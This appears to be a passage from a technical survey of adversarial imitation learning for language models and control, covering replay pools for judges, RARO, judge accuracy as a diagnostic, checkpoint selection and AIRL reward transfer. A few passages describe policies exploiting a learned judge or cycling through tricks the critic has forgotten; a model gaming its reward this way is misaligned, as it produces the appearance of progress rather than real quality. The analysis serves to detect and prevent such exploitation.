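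Thanh-Tung and Tran say discriminators forget because each update uses no information about earlier generators, and because the current classification task can differ so much from earlier ones that learning one undoes another. They argue that gradient penalties reduce forgetting, as do optimisers with momentum, which average over past gradients. In their tests on handwritten digits, discriminators with a gradient penalty kept scoring real images above nearby distorted ones, and many generated digits stopped changing from one numeral to another. A more direct remedy is to keep showing the judge old samples.

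### Persistent negatives

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues added old samples to the judge's training in GAD. Their method stores the latest 4,096 comparisons, each with a prompt, the teacher's answer and an answer from the policy. Half of each judge batch comes from this pool and half from the current policy. The old comparisons replace fresh ones, so the judge trains on the same number of examples as in plain GAD. The policy still learns only from its fresh answers.

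The pool changes N, an answer's probability among the negatives, and therefore the ideal score, log(E / N). To derive that score, take two answers i and j, with d as the first one's score minus the second's. Together they contribute

Eᵢ · Nⱼ · log(1 + e^(−d)) + Eⱼ · Nᵢ · log(1 + e^d)

to the average loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

d = log(Eᵢ / Nᵢ) − log(Eⱼ / Nⱼ)

and the score log(E / N) meets this condition for every pair at once.

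Ma and colleagues illustrate the effect with two kinds of answer, A and B, in the same proportions as at the start of the two-action example. With only fresh negatives, the ideal judge scores A above B by 2.77. If half the negatives instead come from a pool of old samples split equally between A and B, the negatives are 35% A and 65% B overall, and the gap falls to 2.01. A still scores higher, but the scores depend less on one snapshot of the policy.

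With only two kinds of answer, this smaller gap wouldn't change the policy's update, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The pool matters when it changes the order or the relative spacing of the scores. Suppose the policy used to hallucinate and has switched to refusing:

| Answer | Teacher | Policy now | Pool | Score, fresh negatives | Score, half from pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
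| Correct | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hallucinated | 5% | 1% | 49% | 1.61 | −1.61 |
| Refusal | 5% | 49% | 1% | −2.28 | −1.61 |

The ideal judge trained on fresh negatives scores hallucinated answers highest, because the policy now produces them less often than the teacher does. Training on the pool instead makes the correct answer score highest.

The experiments used two policies, three training seeds for each, and three language models as evaluators. The table gives the average score over four test sets, where 50 means parity with a reference answer.

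| Policy | Evaluator | Fine-tuned | GAD | With old negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The method scored an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than GAD, and it scored higher in all 24 combinations of policy, evaluator and test set. These results are not independent, since the evaluators graded the same answers. Still, the gain is about as large as GAD's gain over fine-tuning, and it requires no extra judge training.

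Ma and colleagues also tracked how often the judge scored the teacher's answer above a fresh policy answer. In one run of 748 updates, this accuracy fell below chance six times with GAD and once with the pool, with lows of 0.41 and 0.46 respectively. Six dips are under 1% of the updates, so they probably don't explain the whole gain. Each judge was also trained against a different policy, whose answers may have been easier or harder to classify. When both final judges scored the same answers, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.80.

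### RARO

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of what happens when a language-model judge has no old samples. Its method, RARO, uses a single model as both policy and critic. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and then answers it. As the critic, it receives the expert's and the policy's answers unlabelled, reasons about them, and either says which one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.

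GRPO trains both roles in the same batch. For maths problems, the rewards are:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The critic therefore does best by declaring a tie unless it is more than 55% sure.

The tie option reduces noise in the reward near equilibrium, where the policy's answers are as good as the expert's and a critic that must choose between them can only guess. In a group of 16 equally good answers, such a critic gives about eight a reward of 1 and the rest 0, so GRPO reinforces half of them at random. If the critic declares a tie every time, all 16 get 0.6 and the policy doesn't change. The noise arises because RARO's critic returns a single verdict. A judge that reported D would give each of these answers about one half.

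When the policy and critic share one model, there is no need to choose an update ratio or separate learning rates, but the two roles still have to be balanced by weighting their losses. Cai and colleagues gave the critic's loss a weight of 8/9 on maths, 2/3 on poetry and 1/2 on a number puzzle. They also kept every past policy answer and drew half of the critic's comparisons from these.

The main maths test used DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 problems with known answers. "Best alternative" in the table is the strongest other method that doesn't use a verifier. In each case, that method rewarded reasoning that made the expert's answer more likely.

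| Policy | Fine-tuned | Best alternative | RARO | Verifier as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

On the puzzle, where the task is to combine four numbers to make 24, RARO reached 54.4%, close to the 57.7% reached with a verifier and well above the 40.7% reached with fine-tuning. On poetry, where no verifier exists, GPT-5 chose the 7B model's poem over the human one 25% of the time after RARO and 5.9% of the time after fine-tuning. Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with a verifier, and RARO also needed more steps on the puzzle.

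The maths results don't show that the critic can replace an answer key, because the expert data are the reference answers. A correct policy answer usually matches the reference answer it is compared with, which makes a tie the obvious verdict. The critic has to work out which answer is right only when the two differ.

Cai and colleagues then removed one component at a time from the 1.5B model's training on DeepMath:

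| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| One answer at a time instead of pairs | 36.9% |
| No reasoning by the critic | 35.9% |
| No old samples | 35.4% |

Removing the old samples did the most harm, lowering accuracy to the level of fine-tuning. The critic's reward began to swing sharply after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic output only ties. Cai and colleagues say that the policy had learned to cycle through a fixed set of tricks, reusing each one after the critic had forgotten it.

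Two other variants failed in different ways. Judging one answer at a time made the policy's reward much noisier, and a critic that didn't reason always declared a tie, which left the policy with nothing to learn from. In the full method, the share of ties settled at around 70%.

The limited number of test problems (635) alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about two points. The evidence that keeping old samples helps is therefore fairly good, but the smaller effects of the tie option and the shared model could be due to chance. Keeping old samples didn't remove all instability, since the rewards still oscillated on poetry.

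### How old the samples can be

Old samples bias the reward because the judge compares the expert with a mixture of past and present policies. Suppose the policy in Ma and colleagues' two-answer example already chooses A 80% of the time, as the teacher does, but the pool of old samples is still evenly split between A and B. A judge trained with only fresh negatives would score A and B equally. If half the negatives come from the pool, the judge scores A higher by 0.77 and pushes the policy past its target. The bias disappears only when the pool matches the current policy.

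Ma and colleagues prove that the pool reduces the judge's average squared error if it lowers the variance by more than the square of this bias. They assume that a judge trained on fresh negatives is unbiased, which is unlikely for a real network. They don't measure the bias or the reduction in variance.

Control research has the same problem with discriminators that train on stored samples, as in DAC. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) notes that such samples change the divergence being minimised, so the policy is no longer guaranteed to recover the expert's behaviour. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Chen, Giammarino and colleagues, 2024) shows that the guarantee survives if the discriminator reuses samples from only the most recent policies, and the number of those policies grows more slowly than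 √K, where K is the number of training rounds. Each policy step in the paper's algorithm is proportional to 1/√K, so the oldest policy whose samples are reused gets closer to the current one as K grows.

The proof assumes a finite table of states and actions and unlimited expert data, and it gives no window size for a particular run. Its useful principle is that a policy can safely use older samples if it changes slowly.

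Two other approaches try to remove the bias. One gives old samples more weight if the current policy is likely to produce them, but Chen and colleagues note that this makes the estimates much noisier. The noise would be severe for long answers, where the probability ratios multiply across hundreds of tokens. The other, from *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019), rewrites the original objective so that old samples can be used to estimate it, but the new objective is harder to optimise.

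The language-model methods differ in how long they keep old samples. Ma and colleagues' pool covers only about 16 steps, so it can't protect against the return of a fault that disappeared 100 steps ago. R-AIRL keeps the 50 most recent batches, and RARO keeps all its samples. None of these papers compares different window lengths.

How long to keep old samples probably depends on what the judge measures. A wrong answer to a maths problem stays wrong, so RARO can keep it among the negatives without misleading the critic. When the judge measures likeness to an expert, it matters how often each style appears among the negatives, and old samples can lead the judge to keep penalising a style that the policy once overused but now uses as often as the expert does.

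## Checking whether the loop is working

In supervised training, a falling loss on held-out data is good evidence of progress. An adaptive reward loop has no equivalent measure, because the policy's reward rises both when the policy improves and when the judge gets worse.

In the two-action example, the expert picks A 80% of the time and the reward is D. An untrained judge that outputs one half for everything gives the policy an average reward of 0.50. If the judge then becomes ideal while the policy's share of A rises from 20% to 50%, the average reward falls to 0.45, even though the policy has halved its distance from the expert. Once the policy matches the expert, the average reward is 0.50, the same as with the untrained judge.

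A fixed reward can also be misleading. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2023) rebuilt six imitation algorithms on a common base. Three of them failed, including RED, whose reward is fixed before the policy starts training. The inferred rewards still rose during failed runs. The critic's predictions added no information about the failure because they derive from the same rewards.

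### What judge accuracy can show

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the expert samples a judge classifies correctly and the policy samples it classifies correctly. Suppose the judge labels a set S of possible samples "expert" and everything else "policy". Its balanced accuracy is

½ · [E(S) + 1 − P(S)] = ½ + ½ · [E(S) − P(S)]

where E(S) and P(S) are the probabilities that the expert and the policy produce something in S. The best choice of S contains every sample that the expert produces more often than the policy does. The difference E(S) − P(S) is then the total variation distance between the two, so

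best possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ · total variation distance

If the expert picks A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the policy does the reverse, the total variation distance between them is 0.6. Given equal numbers of choices from each, no judge can identify who made a single choice with more than 80% accuracy. This limit falls to 65% when the policy picks A half the time and to 50% when it matches the expert.

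A real judge may fall short of this limit, but it can exceed it only by luck on a small sample. High accuracy on held-out samples therefore shows that the policy differs from the expert. If accuracy is near 50%, the policy may match the expert, or the judge may be too weak to detect the difference.

When answers can be checked, the formula can separate these cases. In RAL's multiplication task, every reference product is correct. If 5% of the policy's products are wrong and nothing else distinguishes them from the reference products, an ideal judge reaches only 52.5% accuracy. If 40% were wrong, it would reach 70%, so a judge at 50% would be weak. Bou and colleagues found that judge accuracy approached 50% as the policy improved, while the judge's scores still tracked the size of the policy's errors.

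Plain accuracy also depends on the mix of samples. RAL adds a reference answer to the judge's batch for every policy answer but leaves out malformed policy answers. If half the policy's answers are malformed, two thirds of the batch are references, and a judge that labels everything "reference" has 67% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

For judges that learn from pairs, accuracy instead means the share of pairs in which the judge scores the expert's answer higher. For an ideal judge, this is at least as high as the balanced accuracy. In a GAD run by Ma and colleagues, it averaged 89% on fresh policy answers. Outside evaluators still found that GAD improved its policies, so a judge's reward can remain useful even when the judge can usually tell the policy's answers from the teacher's. Ma and colleagues caution that each run's judge faces its own policy, so the accuracy curve reflects both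 the judge and the policy. To compare two judges, a developer should have both score the same fixed set of answers.

### Testing with a fresh classifier

The judge inside the loop is a poor instrument for measuring the final policy, because its training depends on everything that happened earlier in the run. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, note that a co-trained discriminator may have overfitted to particular artefacts of the generator. They propose training a new classifier instead:

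1. Collect expert samples that the loop has never used and an equal number of new policy samples.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a new classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would produce.

If the expert and the policy are identical, the accuracy on n test samples is roughly normally distributed around 50%, with a standard error of √(1 / 4n). With 200 test samples, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the accuracy will fall within about 7 points of 50% about 95% of the time. With 1,000 samples, it will fall within about 3 points equally often.

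A small test can easily miss a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the chance that the test detects a difference is approximately

Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% passes this test only 41% of the time with 200 samples, but 94% of the time with 1,000. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead of counting right and wrong labels, which keeps information about how confident it was.

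For language models, all answers to one prompt should go on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise, the classifier can learn about the test prompts during training. The test set should also have only one policy answer per prompt, because answers to the same prompt are not independent samples.

A fresh classifier can also be weak. A sensible control is to run the same test on a policy known to be worse, such as an early checkpoint. If the classifier can't separate that policy from the expert either, its 50% accuracy on the final policy isn't evidence that the final policy matches the expert.

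Lopez-Paz and Oquab found the opposite failure when they tested image generators. Classifiers working from raw pixels were almost perfectly accurate on every generator, however good its images looked, because every generator left faint checkerboard patterns. When the test was run instead on features from a network trained on natural photographs, the results differed between generators. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest using such rankings to choose models, though they acknowledge that the rankings are difficult to check objectively.

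Text can also contain superficial patterns that give away its source, such as an overused opening phrase, so the test is worth running both on full answers and on just the features that matter for the task. If accuracy is near-perfect on the full answers but near 50% on the features, the remaining differences are mostly ones the developer doesn't care about, as long as the features capture quality.

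### Choosing settings and checkpoints without the true reward

Researchers usually tune imitation learning methods using the true reward, even though these methods are meant to work without it. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) finds that reward-based measures are still the most used. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) asked how much performance drops when the true reward is unavailable for tuning.

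They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks, using behavioural cloning, an adversarial method similar to DAC, and PWIL, which minimises a bound on the Wasserstein distance to the expert. They then simulated 100 developers for each combination of task and algorithm. Each developer tried 25 random configurations, used a proxy for the true score to pick one, and was assigned that configuration's true score.

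| Proxy | What it measures | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| State divergence | Wasserstein distance between the policy's states and the demonstrations' | Best for all three algorithms |
| Action error | Squared difference from the expert's actions in the expert's states | Worse, but some choices reached at least 75% of the expert's score |
| Unfamiliarity | Prediction error of a network trained on expert data, as in RED | Good on walking, weaker on hand manipulation |
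| Learned return | Total reward from the imitation method itself | Poor, and usually worse than action error |

When the simulated developers also used state divergence to choose the algorithm, their policies scored about as well as the demonstrator. Using state divergence to pick an earlier checkpoint almost always helped further, unless the task was already nearly solved. Computing these proxies on held-out rather than training demonstrations made little difference.

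Hussenot and colleagues attribute the adversarial method's poor results with learned return to its changing reward, which makes scores hard to compare across runs or steps. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) tries to correct for this by dividing the policy's learned reward by the expert's under the same discriminator. In the two-action example, with an ideal judge and D as the reward, this ratio rises from 0.47 to 1 as the policy goes from choosing A 20% of the time to 80%. But the ratio is also 1 when a judge outputs one half for everything, so the correction removes drift in the scale but doesn't reveal a weak judge.

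State divergence has limits too. The demonstrations came from trained policies, and the distance was computed from a robot's positions and speeds. For text, a developer would have to compare numerical representations of answers, which can be very similar for a correct answer and a wrong one. Robotics researchers are also looking for proxies that are easier to compute. *RACE* (2026) proposes a score for choosing robot checkpoints without running the policies, and *DataMIL* (2025) found that choosing training data by a proxy instead of real trials reduced performance only slightly on four tasks.

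An alternative is to tune on a similar task that has a known reward and reuse the settings. This worked less well than tuning by state divergence, even when Hussenot and colleagues tuned on all the other tasks in the same group. Settings for adversarial methods could transfer very badly. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, settings tuned on Hopper scored 1.19 on Hopper but 0.12 on Ant and 0.06 on Humanoid. Behavioural cloning with settings tuned on Hopper scored 0.77 on Ant and 0.45 on Humanoid.

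Comparisons between methods therefore depend on how much tuning each one received. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank tuned every algorithm with 30 rounds of automated search for each amount of expert data. GAIL, with the improvements published since 2016, did well throughout. Cloning was far behind with five demonstrations but competitive on some tasks with 25. On Walker, its score rose from 909 to 4,956, while GAIL scored about 5,100 with either number of demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, cloning with 25 demonstrations scored less than half as much as GAIL. The search used the true reward, so these results apply to developers who can measure success.

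Orsini and colleagues found that rescaling the networks' inputs to a common range often affected performance much more than the choice of reward mapping or reinforcement-learning algorithm. Rescaling helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

### From symptom to cause

Most warning signs have more than one explanation, and some of those explanations are harmless.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
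|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy stuck near 100% | The policy is still far from the expert; the judge uses a shortcut; the judge has memorised the expert data | Score held-out expert samples: low scores point to memorisation. Then train a fresh classifier without the suspected shortcut: if accuracy drops to near 50%, the shortcut was responsible |
| Sawtooth reward | The judge keeps correcting new exploits; the policy is cycling through old ones | Score old policy answers with the current judge: low scores point to correction, high scores to forgetting |
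| Length drift | The judge rewards length itself; better answers need more words | Score padded and shortened versions of the same answers |
| Collapsing diversity | The judge doesn't penalise repetition; the expert data are narrow too | Measure the expert data's diversity the same way, then check whether the judge scores the repeated theme below others |
| Flat scores within a group | The answers are equally good; the judge can't rank them | Add answers of known, different quality and see whether their scores separate |
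| Rising reward, falling outside evaluation | The policy is exploiting the judge; the outside evaluator has a bias | Use a second, unrelated evaluator and read the answers |

Whether the first symptom, easy separation, indicates a shortcut depends on where the policy starts. *TAD* (2026), which adapts GAD's approach to robot policies, starts its policy from a different demonstration dataset than the teacher's. Easy separation early in such a run doesn't indicate a shortcut, because the policy hasn't yet been trained long enough to resemble the teacher.

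RAL's reward and judge accuracy followed a sawtooth pattern when the policy wrote paper abstracts. In the experiment on grant abstracts, the judge's accuracy on current answers repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on stored answers stayed high. Outside evaluators also mistook more of the policy's abstracts for real ones than they had before training, so this sawtooth was probably a sign that the loop was working. However, the judge had trained on the stored answers and may have memorised them. A stricter test would keep some old answers out of the replay buffer and use them only for checking.

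A check for length drift needs two baselines, the teacher's average length and the model's own average before training. On Vicuna, one of GAD's test sets, the smallest Qwen policy averaged 518 tokens to the teacher's 379, but it had already averaged 521 before training. On the LMSYS prompts, its average did grow, from 339 tokens to 438. Ye and colleagues conclude that GAD keeps the original model's length distribution, which fits the Vicuna figures much better than the LMSYS ones.

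Diversity measures must also suit the kind of collapse. The oyster abstracts that RAL's policy wrote under a frozen judge were worded differently from one another, so a count of repeated phrases could have missed the collapse. Measuring the distance between the abstracts' embeddings revealed it.

Counting the groups with nonzero advantages is not enough to check for flat scores, because under GRPO even tiny random differences between scores produce nonzero advantages. On molecular formulas, Bou and colleagues found many more such groups with a judge than with a verifier. Their better evidence is that the judge gave higher scores to formulas with fewer wrong atoms.

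### Outside checks on language models

A verifier kept out of the reward is the strongest check, because it measures success directly. RAL had one on three tasks, and VARL had one on Countdown-Code. Open-ended writing has no such verifier, so researchers rely on other language models and on people to judge it.

Using several evaluators guards against the quirks of one. Ma and colleagues used three evaluators from two model families and reported their scores separately because the scales differ. Agreement among evaluators is weaker evidence than it appears, since they can make the same mistakes. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, text that persuaded one frozen judge also persuaded others.

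Human readers and language models can miss different things. The untrained policy's grant abstracts fooled biomedical readers far more often than they fooled language models. Ye and colleagues asked people to compare GAD's answers with those of the original and fine-tuned models. In almost all comparisons, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time, which supports the automatic scores from GPT-4o.

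Those scores need support from other evidence because GPT-4o also helped choose the checkpoints. An outside judge that selects checkpoints becomes part of the optimisation, even if it never supplies a reward. GAD saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about 32 during adversarial training. If all 32 were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 0.5 points, the highest score would be about a point too high on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints share much of their error.

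Ye and colleagues selected the fine-tuned models in the same way, so much of the inflation cancels when the policy is compared with them. The inflation remains in the comparison with the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, because there were no teacher checkpoints to choose from. The 14-billion-parameter policy's lead over the teacher, 52.1 to 51.7, is small enough for selection alone to explain.

Selection also favours whatever the evaluator is biased towards. Hussenot and colleagues found that selecting by action error tended to favour behavioural cloning even when another algorithm was better, probably because cloning minimises that same error. New test prompts remove the lucky scores but not this bias, so the final evaluation needs both new prompts and a different evaluator. A developer who keeps adjusting the loop after seeing the final evaluator's scores is optimising against that evaluator too.

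RAL's hidden verifiers never entered the reward, but Bou and colleagues used them to find each run's best checkpoint. The reported accuracies therefore show what RAL can reach when a developer chooses the checkpoint with an answer key. A developer without one might choose a worse checkpoint from the same run.

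## Reusing the learned reward after training

Adversarial training produces a discriminator as well as a policy. A developer might keep the discriminator to train another policy, rank answers or locate mistakes. This works only if its score is still meaningful without the policy it trained against.

Once the policy matches the expert, GAIL's ideal discriminator gives every action the same reward, so a new policy can't learn from it. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) rejects GAIL's discriminator as a reward for this reason.

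Real runs stop before that point, but the remaining differences in D's output can mislead a new policy. Suppose the policy in the two-action example ends at 85% A, slightly above the expert's 80%. The ideal D is then 0.48 for A and 0.57 for B. A new policy trained on this frozen discriminator would always choose B, which the expert chooses only 20% of the time.

Forgetting makes this worse. Fu and colleagues note that it is hard to train a new policy from scratch on the reward from the end of training, because that reward overfits to the latest policy's samples. They reduced the problem by adding policy samples from the previous 20 rounds to the discriminator's negative examples.

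### Two rewards for the same behaviour

A reward can be informative and still differ from the one the expert was pursuing. Fu and colleagues show this with three states. In state S, a robot can press button a, which takes it to state A, or button b, which takes it to state B. From either state it returns to S. Here are two possible rewards:

| Step | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Press a in S | 0 | +1 |
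| Press b in S | 0 | −1 |
| Return from A | +1 | 0 |
| Return from B | −1 | 0 |

Under both rewards, a round trip through A earns +1 and one through B earns −1. Button a is the best choice either way, so no demonstration in this environment can distinguish the two rewards. If the buttons are swapped so that a leads to B, the robot should switch to b under the first reward. Under the second, it keeps pressing a, and each trip earns −1 as measured by the first reward.

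The second reward is a shaped version of the first. Potential-based shaping gives every state s a potential Φ(s) and adds

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel, apart from the first potential, which the policy can't influence, and the last, which is zero or negligible. The best policy therefore stays the same. In the example, γ is 1 and the potentials are 0 for S, 1 for A and −1 for B. The trouble is that the second reward ties each potential to a button instead of to the state the robot actually reaches. Once the buttons lead elsewhere, the additions no longer cancel.

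### How much the demonstrations determine

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much remains open. They assume an expert that maximises reward plus a bonus of weight λ for randomness, so it takes every action sometimes but favours better ones. For any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward

reward(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · [average of v over the next states]

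that makes the expert's policy π optimal and gives each state the value v(s). Demonstrations reveal π but nothing about v. In an environment with 16 states and four actions, the reward consists of 64 numbers. The policy fixes 48 of them and leaves 16 free.

Observing the expert under different conditions can remove this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics, or two different discount factors, determine a shared reward up to a constant. In the button example, seeing the expert switch to b after the swap rules out the second reward. But the proof assumes exact knowledge of both policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that conditions developed for that case can't guarantee transfer when only demonstrations are available.

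A further ambiguity arises if the reward may depend on the state an action leads to. Suppose an action wins or loses with equal probability. A reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing averages zero, and so does the reverse, so the expert behaves the same under both. In a new environment where the action always wins, the first reward gives it +1 and the second gives it −1. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this ambiguity leaves the average learned reward unconstrained wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the goal is only to find the best policy in the original environment.

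### AIRL's discriminator

AIRL, the method Fu and colleagues introduced, tries to recover a reusable reward from one environment. It builds on Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole of E / (E + P), even when a program could compute the policy's probability P directly. Finn and colleagues put P into the formula and train a network f to supply the rest:

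D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + P)

The ideal D still changes with the policy, but the ideal f is log E, which doesn't depend on the policy. In the two-action example, f is ideally −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B throughout training. Finn and colleagues prove that this form of adversarial training is equivalent to an algorithm for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the expert's probability of producing a trajectory rises exponentially with the trajectory's total reward. Under that assumption, log E is the reward plus a constant.

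Finn and colleagues' formula scores whole trajectories, and when Fu and colleagues tried it, it failed on all but the simplest of four control tasks. AIRL therefore scores single steps, with P as the policy's probability of the action in that state. The ideal f is then the log of the expert's action probability, which measures how good an action is compared with the overall value of the state. But this comparison holds only in the training environment, so as a reward it fails in the same way as the second reward in the button example.

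AIRL's other change is to split f into two learned parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the estimated reward and h is a potential that absorbs the shaping. In a deterministic environment where the true reward r depends only on the state, the ideal f equals r(s) + γ · V(s′) − V(s), where V is the value of a state to the expert. Setting g to r and h to V matches it exactly. Fu and colleagues prove that no other match exists, up to constants, under these conditions:

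1. The true reward depends only on the state, so it can't include the cost of an action, such as the energy it uses.
2. The environment is deterministic.
3. All states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and links can run through intermediate states.
4. Training reaches the ideal f. The policy must match the expert, and the expert must be optimal for the true reward plus a bonus for randomness.

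After training, the developer keeps g and discards the rest.

The button example violates the third condition. S can lead to A or B, but no state can lead to both S and A, so the robot always alternates between S and one of the other two states. The true reward is 0 for S, +1 for A and −1 for B. Adding 5 to S and subtracting 5 from the other two gives 5, −4 and −6, but a round trip from S still earns +1 through A and −1 through B. If a new environment lets the robot stay in S, the altered reward makes staying the best choice, although staying earns nothing under the true reward. Allowing the robot to stay in S during training would satisfy the condition and rule out the altered reward.

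### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward under new dynamics was optimal. When the reward could also depend on actions, the new policy did only slightly better than random.

In the maze test, a point had to go around a wall to reach a goal. Fu and colleagues learned the reward with the gap on one side, then moved the gap to the other side and trained a new policy on that reward. Only the state-based version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked.

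The harder test used a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, that had learned to run forward. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs, then trained a new policy on each learned reward. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| What the new environment received | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL's reward, states only | 130.3 |
| Whole-trajectory reward, states only | −43.4 |
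| Whole-trajectory reward, states and actions | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, unchanged | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned a new gait, turning to face forward and crawling on its hind legs. The reward did transfer, although the ant scored only 41% of what it scored when trained with the true reward. The GAIL row doesn't test GAIL's discriminator, because Fu and colleagues transferred GAIL's policy without training it further.

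AIRL's network for g was also linear in these tests, while h had two layers. A linear g may have helped by limiting how much of the expert's route it could encode.

Restricting the reward to states can worsen imitation in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward based on states and actions but 892 with states only. On the intact ant, the scores were 1,239 and 1,089, respectively.

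### Later criticism and repairs

Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues' linking condition leaves the role of actions unclear. If an environment offers only one action but chance can lead from any state to any other, all states are linked, yet watching the expert reveals nothing about the reward. They correct the condition and prove that, in deterministic environments, demonstrations determine a state-based reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. In random environments, the same holds if each state offers enough independent actions to distinguish all its possible next states.

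Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different condition. Let M be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, and I the identity matrix. The condition is

rank(M − I) = number of states − 1

which holds when the expert's behaviour eventually settles into a single set of states, whatever the start. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large environments almost always satisfy it. They model the unknown matrix as random and prove that M − I then has one singular value of zero while the rest are close to one.

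However, this rank condition is not sufficient for transfer. The button example satisfies it, because the robot keeps returning to S, yet the altered reward of 5, −4 and −6 still explains the expert's behaviour and does not transfer. The random model also differs from most control tasks, because nearly every state can lead to every other in one step, while a robot can only reach nearby positions. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou extend the proof to a few obstacles, but in their simulations the singular values moved further from one as the barriers grew wider.

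Several groups had replaced AIRL's policy update with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored samples, and found that the learned rewards transferred poorly. Both papers recommend learning the reward with PPO, which uses fresh samples, and then training the new policy with SAC, advice that doesn't depend on this proof. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou report significantly better transfer with this combination. The first paper attributes the poor transfer to SAC's bonus for randomness, which ties the recovered reward to the source environment, while the second attributes it to noise from samples that an older policy produced.

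Other fixes change how the reward is learned. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lets the reward depend on actions and trains the potential to measure empowerment, which is roughly how much control the agent has over what happens next. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) argues that separating the reward from the dynamics is not enough, because a discriminator's reward also depends on the policy it trained against. It proposes an ensemble of discriminators.

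In *RILe*, Albaba, Christen and colleagues (2024) object that AIRL's reward remains tied to the discriminator. They train a separate agent to choose the policy's rewards, using the discriminator's output as that agent's reward. This is meant to guide the policy better at each stage of training. However, a reward that adapts to the policy's current stage may not be suitable for reuse with another policy.

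### What remains ambiguous for language models

Shaping is a much smaller problem when a language model's whole answer counts as one action. The episode ends after the answer, where the potential is zero, so shaping only subtracts Φ(prompt) from the score of every answer to that prompt. This doesn't change the ranking of those answers, and GRPO cancels the constant. The constant matters only when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to keep the best tenth of a dataset. An agent that uses tools over many steps faces the same problem as in the control setting, because a changed tool can have the same effect as the swapped buttons.

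The score's dependence on the last negatives is more serious. Suppose the expert and the final policy both refuse 5% of requests, so the log density ratio for refusals is zero. If a developer then uses this discriminator to rank answers from a model that refuses half the time, refusals receive no penalty. A discriminator trained against that model would score them −2.3.

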